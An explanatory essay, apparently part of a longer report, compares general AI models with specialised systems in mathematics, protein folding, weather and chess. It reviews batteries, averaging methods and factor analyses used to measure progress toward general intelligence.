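OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a language model with 175 billion parameters that could perform many different tasks without any change to those parameters. Users gave it a task by describing it or showing a few examples. Someone who wanted a translation could type three English phrases with their French versions, then a fourth English phrase, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern.

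GPT-3's results against specialised models were uneven. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 71.2%, while a specialised system that could look up documents scored 68.0%. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-comprehension tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and the best specialised model scored 89.0. One of those tests asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. It added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 9% of five-digit sums right.

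In 2022, Shadbolt described GPT-3 as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, but concluded that AI systems "remain singular task-achieving architectures". That conclusion fit most of the systems in his essay, but not GPT-3.

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that extended the same idea beyond language. It captioned images, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted words, pixels, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of tokens and trained the network to predict what came next. Gato handled 604 tasks and reached at least half an expert's score on more than 450 of them.

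Half of an expert's score is a weak result, and Gato reached the human average on only 23 Atari games, while a version that the same researchers trained only on Atari did so on 44. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this loss of performance in broader systems. But DeepMind had kept Gato small, at 1.2 billion parameters, so that it could control a robot in real time, and a larger network might have lost less. Gato also learned most of its control skills by imitating specialised agents, which made it unlikely to surpass them. Researchers have since trained robots on data from many different machines, but the clearest test of whether a generalist could beat specialists came from mathematics.

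### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, with a maximum score of 42. Google DeepMind attempted the contest's problems with specialised systems in 2024 and with a general language model in 2025.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof. AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems, and AlphaProof worked on the rest. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, treating a proof as a game in which each legal move is a valid step. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google later replaced both systems in the contest with Gemini Deep Think, a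 version of its general model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 |
| Score | 28 | 35 |
| Gold-medal threshold | 29 | 35 |
| Input | Experts' translations into formal language | The official problem text |
| Time | Up to three days | The normal contest limit |

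The general model therefore scored seven points more, with less help and less time. TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* quotes the contest's president, who said graders found most of the model's solutions easy to follow. OpenAI reported the same score of 35 that year for its own experimental general model.

The table makes the comparison look cleaner than it is, because the two years had different problems and Gemini got some special preparation. According to TechBriefly's *Google's AI just aced a math olympiad* (2025), Google gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and general tips for approaching Olympiad problems. Gemini was a general model, but it ran in a special set-up that differed from the product customers were using.

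Specialised systems improved over the same year too. Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which writes its solutions in Lean, also solved five of the six problems from 2025. So the general models had matched the best specialised systems but not surpassed them. This was still a big change from Gato, whose breadth had clearly reduced its performance.

### Open problems solved in 2026

Open research problems are a harder test than Olympiad problems, which have known solutions. AI's early successes on open problems were modest. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It uses a general language model to write programs and an automatic scorer to select the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in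 the rest.

The model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was a much bigger result. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as such a power, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that the power can be 1.014.

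A general-purpose reasoning model produced this result. OpenAI (2026) says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, equipped it with proof-search software or aimed it at this problem in particular. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

Breadth may even have helped, because the proof answers a geometry question with advanced tools from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter here. Someone building a program to search for arrangements of points would have had no obvious reason to include them.

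The September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took a great deal more organisation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and gives an account of how the company found the proof:

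1. Staff gave separate groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in approximately 50 hours.
3. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and included that solution in their prompts.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
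5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean and checking it.

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, this was a general model in a special set-up. The company describes an internal model with unprecedented results on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", but does not say how much of the training was mathematical. People also chose the problem and redirected the work while it was under way.

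OpenAI began its own work after hearing rumours about research by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used OpenAI and Anthropic models on related equations. OpenAI denies having seen their research, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for the whole effort, including the other problems, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, so its share would be about $6.5 million.

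OpenAI's next release suggests that a general model can do original mathematics without thousands of agents or an elaborate harness. In October the company published 372 results from an internal model on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

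The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November depended more on a human expert. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic employee had asked Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that it had raised the share of zeros (the points the hypothesis describes) proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

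Alpöge then worked on the full problem with Claude for months. By his account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running column on mathematics and AI, says the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. The case therefore illustrates what a general model can contribute to an expert's work, but it is poor evidence of what the model could have done alone.

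The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct, after dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked the result. Those checking programs are extremely narrow. A general model can propose a proof on almost any subject, but mathematicians trust this one because specialised programs have verified every step.

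Specialised AI also contributed to the year's discoveries. Forkast reported that a team led by Anima Anandkumar at Caltech released a solution to a closely related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, the day before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The team used a neural network designed for physics equations instead of a general language model. General systems can do a wider range of tasks. The same trained model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and has finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, whereas no copy of MuZero could have done both.

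### Where specialised systems still lead

Protein structure prediction is the strongest counterexample. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At the field's main blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, and its designers built facts about three-dimensional geometry into the network. Ordinary text contains little of this information, so training a general model on more text is an inefficient way to match AlphaFold's accuracy.

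Even within protein structure prediction, a more general method was less accurate than AlphaFold. In 2023 researchers at Meta described ESMFold, which relies on a model trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. It was up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold but scored 0.68 against AlphaFold's 0.85 on the 2020 test proteins, where 1 is a perfect match.

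In weather forecasting, specialised AI competes mainly with physics-based simulations. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat the leading European simulation on 97.2% of 1,320 measures in a 2024 study, and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its simulation in February 2025. These AI models learn from decades of measurements on a global grid, and a chatbot has no advantage in learning from such data.

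However, some systems within the field are becoming broader. Researchers train Microsoft's Aurora, described in 2025, on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then adapt it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves or the paths of tropical cyclones. Aurora is much broader than a rainfall predictor, but it still can't do unrelated work such as drafting a contract.

After AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, and it has dominated the main computer championship since then. Its rating on the leading list of chess programs is above 3,600. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general language models, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Language models have improved a great deal since, but Stockfish can examine tens of millions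 of positions a second, and a general model cannot come close to that by reasoning in words.

A general agent that can run code doesn't need to match specialised systems, because it can run Stockfish or send a protein sequence to AlphaFold. Specialised systems can remain the best in their fields while general ones become their most frequent users. This is close to the arrangement Drexler expected, except that a general agent does the coordinating.

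Cost is the other reason to prefer a specialised model. A company that sorts a million emails a day doesn't need to pay for a model that can prove theorems. In 2024 researchers at Predibase adapted ten small models to 31 tasks each, and reported that the adapted models beat GPT-4 by ten points on average. Predibase sold that kind of adaptation, and GPT-4 is now long outdated, so the accuracy gap may not hold against current models. The cost saving is more durable. Nvidia researchers estimated in 2025 that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

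Developers often train these small models on the output of large general ones. Gato was a general model trained on the output of specialist ones, but training now mostly runs in the other direction. Small purpose-built programs have also done well on some of Chollet's puzzles, so the preference for specialists extends beyond routine office work.

### Limits of case histories

Developers choose which contests to enter and which results to announce. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem (famous questions that each carry a $1 million award) and a few others, then moved resources to the most promising one. This doesn't make the solution less impressive, but someone who hears only about Navier–Stokes will overestimate how often such efforts succeed. For the October results, OpenAI did publish the number of problems it attempted, which is more useful for forecasting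 than the number it solved.

Computing power also varies between cases. Shadbolt calculates that the hardware behind AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was about a million times as powerful as Deep Blue, so a comparison between the two reflects twenty years of better chips as well as better methods. A poor harness can also make a generalist look worse than a specialist. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a better harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

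The most serious limitation is that nearly all these contests have answers that someone can check. A chess game has a winner, a computer can verify a proof, and tomorrow's weather will show whether today's forecast was right. OpenAI calls mathematics "a particularly clear testbed" for this reason. Checkable answers also provide a reward for reinforcement learning, so training should work best in these fields. Advising a client or managing a team has no such quick, reliable check, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon general systems will match people at that kind of work.

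## Tests that measure many abilities at once

A case history compares two systems on one task. To find out whether a single system matches people across most cognitive tasks, researchers need a battery, a set of tests that covers many abilities and allows comparison with people. Psychologists have given batteries to people for over a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to that work. Since 2025, two groups have tried to use it.

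### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory classifies human mental abilities. It is based mainly on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. People who are good at repeating lists of digits, for instance, also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, so psychologists infer that both tests draw on one underlying ability.

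Decades of such studies have produced a theory that arranges mental abilities in three levels. The lowest has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a shape or linking a name to a face. The middle level groups these into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do better than average on the others. The theory has academic critics, but nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or not.

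### How the ten-domain score works

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, adapts the theory to machines. The co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The paper's "AGI score" runs from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI, and each of ten domains contributes up to ten points.

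| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
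| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

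The ten points in each domain are divided among narrower abilities, most of which have a pass mark. General knowledge, for example, has five areas worth two points each. To earn the two points for common sense, a system must score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday objects and above 80% on a set about ordinary moral judgements, with no partial credit. To earn the two points for science, it must get the top grade in at least two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American high-school students take.

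Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, accounts for four of the ten points for reasoning. A system can earn two points for solving the puzzles as images and two for solving them from a description in words. In each format, it gets one point for beating at least half of people and two for beating at least 90%.

The pass marks correspond to different levels of human ability. Full marks on Raven's require a place in the top tenth of the population, and the top Advanced Placement grade puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who take the exam, but logical deduction requires only average human accuracy. Many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, saying that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. A system could therefore match most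 educated adults well before it scored 100%.

Different graders can also reach different totals, because the framework is a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and its creators invite people to test systems by hand and judge the results themselves. This should keep the framework useful for longer than an ordinary benchmark, but it makes small differences between two graders' scores hard to interpret.

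### What improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. Another twelve came from handling images and sound: six in auditory processing, four in visual processing and two in the parts of working memory that involve pictures. The version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not process images or sound, so two fifths of the improvement came from adding new kinds of input and output. This is a real increase in breadth, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 is better at learning unfamiliar tasks by itself.

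Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. In one item, a system meets several fictional people, goes through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, and then has to answer questions about those people in a new session. Other items check whether it still follows a user's writing preferences after a week, or remembers the plot of a film from the previous weekend. Both models failed because their parameters are fixed and nothing carries over between sessions.

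Developers work around the problem by giving a model very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, so that it doesn't have to remember anything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive and stop working when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that people who mistake the workaround for memory will misjudge how close AGI is.

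Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, assessed how hard it would be to gain each of the points GPT-5 had missed. They concluded that ordinary engineering would probably be enough for all of them except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja is also a co-author of the score.

Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is good for some domains. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% between May 2024 and August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. The evidence is much weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did barely better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott say little more than that they expect general progress to help. LeCun thinks this is the area where language models need a different design.

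Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly available model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A straight line through the two known scores also passes 95% in the second half of 2028, but two points are a poor basis for a trend. Scores could not reach that level without progress on memory storage, where there had been none.

Nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* relies on the 2025 figures. Recent models would surely do better on some items, so it is a mistake to apply the 57% to them. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to notice that a rule has changed and find the new one. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it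 might pass, though that would add only one point to the total.

### How an average can hide a missing ability

A system that scored 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an AGI score of 81%. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that averaging the domains treats abilities as interchangeable, as if excellent mathematics could make up for having no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

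Fourati's solution is to use a generalised mean, a family of averages with one adjustable setting, *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and *n* is the number of domains. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lower values of *p* give the weakest scores more influence. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The table applies these averages to a system that scores 90% in nine domains.

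| Average | Tenth domain at 0% | Tenth domain at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 81 | 82 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0 | 72 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0 | 50 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 |

The geometric mean is zero in the first column because it multiplies the scores together and at least one of them is zero. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, both far below their arithmetic means.

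The objection is sound, but the geometric mean depends heavily on whether a weak score is exactly zero. As the table shows, raising one domain from 0% to 10% lifts the mean from 0 to 72. To avoid a mean of zero, Fourati replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. That result depends mostly on the number chosen, and a number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10. The combined score is less sensitive to this choice.

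The result also depends on how researchers divide up the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as separate domains, but McGrew's list, reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, combines them. Merging the two would raise GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

A strict rule against zeros also gives odd results for people. A deaf person who could not do any of the auditory tasks would have a geometric mean of zero, however capable they were at everything else. Whether a missing ability prevents general intelligence depends on how widely that ability is needed. Someone who cannot form new memories will struggle at almost any job, but few jobs require judging rhythm.

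Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% on it is close to the 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard language benchmark. This evidence is weak because the percentages are on unrelated scales, the comparison uses a different benchmark for each model, and an easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean just as well. The measure is more useful for showing that a model's average conceals large gaps than for estimating how far away AGI is.

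### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, avoids the problem of averaging across domains by having no total. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in images, sound and text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech or actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest.
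- **Learning:** gaining new knowledge and skills through experience or instruction.
- **Memory:** keeping and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, holding back impulses and switching between approaches.

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The ten-domain score has no separate domain for attention, metacognition or social cognition. It does have one for speed, but Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

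Their procedure has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an audit by an independent organisation.
2. They give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The people get the same instructions and tools as the system.
3. For each faculty, they calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

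A system that beat 99% of people on each of nine faculties but only 20% on learning would average 91%. Its profile would show that most people learn better than it does.

Because the comparison uses a sample of real people, the results also show what level a system has reached, which the ten-domain score, with its mixed pass marks, does not. But a system that matched the typical person on *every* faculty would be more consistent than most of the people in the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but it must still be less than half.

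The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. When it came out, some of the tests needed to profile a real system did not yet exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them.

They also caution that a profile could be misleading, because a test of reasoning might measure something else, such as reading, or a system might have seen the answers in training. Wording can change the results considerably, and the same system can answer the same question very differently on different attempts. They acknowledge that some human faculties may not matter for machines, that machines may have others the list omits, and that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

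The two frameworks differ on what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory in a new session with external tools switched off, so an agent that looked up its own notes would presumably fail. Burnell and colleagues would judge a system by what it achieves, including with any built-in tools, and they deliberately ignore how it stores information, so the same agent might match most people. This is the same disagreement as the one about written scratchpads, and it could determine whether a current system scores near zero or near the human level on long-term memory, where GPT-5 was weakest.

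If AI systems are allowed to use tools, a test of historical knowledge can turn into a test of web searching, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, but forbidding tools means testing a system that nobody uses. For forecasts of what AI will be able to do at work, it is better to test the model with its tools, since employers will get both.

### The tests that GPT-6 Astra has taken

When Brockman and Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither framework had a published result for GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society tried to fill that gap on September 10 by comparing the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950.

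These tests define general intelligence in very different ways. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the Lovelace Test, it must create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether machines could do the jobs people are paid to do, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested having one make coffee in an unfamiliar house. More recently, Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten widely varied tasks and said success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

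There was plenty of evidence of Astra's abilities in some areas, including mathematics, programming and computer use. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate ordinary computer software, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, however, the comparison relies on earlier GPT models rather than Astra. The Society also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

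It also matters which system took a test. A more capable model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. The AGI Society argues that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra, which is the right standard for a claim that one particular model is AGI.

The comparison is a useful inventory, but it can't show whether Astra matches people overall. Astra scored 72.6% on one benchmark and 57.2% on another, but it may not be better at the first kind of task, because the second benchmark may have harder questions. A longer list of passes wouldn't settle the matter either, because researchers have never agreed on which of these tests a general system must pass.

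### Whether human tests suit machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on Raven's puzzles will probably do well at many other mental tasks. That inference can fail completely for a machine. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning tests may not predict an AI system's other abilities, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other domain.

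A battery reduces this problem, since no small program could pass dozens of unrelated tests, but each test may still measure something different in a machine than in a person. A person who hears four nonsense words and puts them in alphabetical order has to hold them in mind, while a language model has them in its input throughout, so the task makes almost no demand on its memory. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text, but this is weak evidence that it could keep track of a complicated situation.

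Poor results can also be misleading. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when they received descriptions in words instead of images. They conclude that the models could reason well enough but had trouble interpreting images. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic made models do worse. But whoever writes the description chooses which features to mention, and noticing those features is part of what the puzzle tests. The gap between the two formats may therefore exaggerate how much of the weakness is visual.

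Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. It also affects people's exams, but it is much harder to rule out for a system trained on a large part of the internet. Several pass marks in the ten-domain score refer to public datasets, including a collection of arithmetic word problems available since 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues tell evaluators to reword questions and to use new but similar ones, and they keep two sets of Raven's puzzles private.

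Keeping test questions private is the best protection against models training on them. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions, so Burnell and colleagues want independent audits. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the developer the questions.

Both frameworks also omit a lot. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory includes smell, touch and bodily movement, but the ten-domain score leaves them out because it is meant to measure mental ability rather than sensors and limbs. The score's example questions are in English, and some of those on culture assume an American reader. It also excludes specialist professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation. For example, a score of 100% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to do a surveyor's job.

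Neither framework measures what a system tends to do when nobody is directing it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the ten-domain definition does not make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A person who answers every question correctly but never notices that a task needs doing would pass the tests but be a poor employee. Burnell and colleagues treat such tendencies, including willingness to take risks, as a separate subject for evaluation, and recommend testing any system on its intended work before deploying it.

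## Studies of whether abilities rise together and transfer

A test battery measures how well one system performs many tasks, but not whether improving one ability improves the others. Some researchers compare the scores of many models and find that scores on different tasks are very strongly correlated. Others train a model on one kind of task and measure how its performance on other tasks changes. Such training does improve performance on other tasks, but far less dependably than the correlations might suggest.

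### One main factor in model scores

Factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, works on models much as it does on people. Suppose researchers give a hundred models tests of law, coding and mathematics. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank and space the models identically, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The researchers find 0.72 for law and coding, 0.63 for law and mathematics, and 0.56 for coding and mathematics. A single hidden factor could produce all three figures if its own correlations with the tests, called loadings, were as follows:

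| Test | Loading | Variation explained (loading squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.9 | 81% |
| Coding | 0.8 | 64% |
| Mathematics | 0.7 | 49% |

The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so for law and coding it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. On average, this factor explains 65% of the variation in scores. If mathematics were uncorrelated with the other two tests, the researchers would need a second factor.

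David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found almost exactly this share in real data. In 2024 they analysed 591 language models and found a factor that loaded on every test and explained 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They called it "artificial general ability", but they also needed a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

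Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had reached a different answer with 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But the two studies disagree less than they seem to, because comprehension correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43). A more general factor could therefore underlie all three, as in the theory of human abilities.

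*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, applied a related technique to models that had only been pretrained. The main component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

Later work has mostly confirmed the main factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found the same share on eight tests in Danish, so the pattern isn't limited to English.

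*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found positive correlations among all six of its main benchmarks, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. Some of its correlations are based on as few as five models, so this is only a hint that coding may be separate from knowledge.

The exact percentages don't mean much, because they depend on which models and tests the researchers include. A sample that ranges from tiny old models to the best current ones will almost automatically produce a large general factor, since the best models beat the tiny ones on every test. The 156-model study presents its result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, which may all be measuring the same thing.

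Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model lacks. If every model in a sample scored zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, there would be no variation for a factor to explain.

### More training on everything

A general factor describes differences between models. Models that score higher on one ability can also score higher on others even if nothing connects those abilities within any one model, so a general factor does not establish that each model has something like general intelligence.

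Suppose a developer trains three models, each on ten times as much French and ten times as much chemistry as the one before. Suppose too that learning either subject does not help with the other. If the models score 30%, 50% and 70% on both subjects, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all of the variation. Yet training the smallest model on more French alone would not improve its chemistry.

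Real developers do something like this, since they usually train bigger models on more text about every subject. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the main components rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Ilić and Gignac's factor is less closely tied to size, which explained only 25% of its variation. But this doesn't show that the factor measures intelligence, because a small model can get far more training data than a larger one, or better data, and size captures neither. Ilić and Gignac themselves suggested that their factor may reflect achievement rather than intelligence.

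The reason abilities rise together matters more for some forecasts than for others. If developers keep training models on more of every kind of task, measured abilities will keep rising together regardless. But models will improve at work they haven't been trained for only if skills transfer to it, and correlations between abilities across models can't establish that.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

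The general factor is still useful for tracking progress. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have taken several of them. The formula is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

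C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with D = 150 and *a* = 0.1, a model with C = 140 should score 27% and one with C = 160 should score 73%.

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and a version of GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch's published data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of 142 scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 19% on FrontierMath. The index counts this gap as a difference in benchmark difficulty, not as unevenness in the model.

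Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. Epoch reported a few days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The scores have no natural meaning outside the scale, so 174 does not correspond to parity with people. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work.

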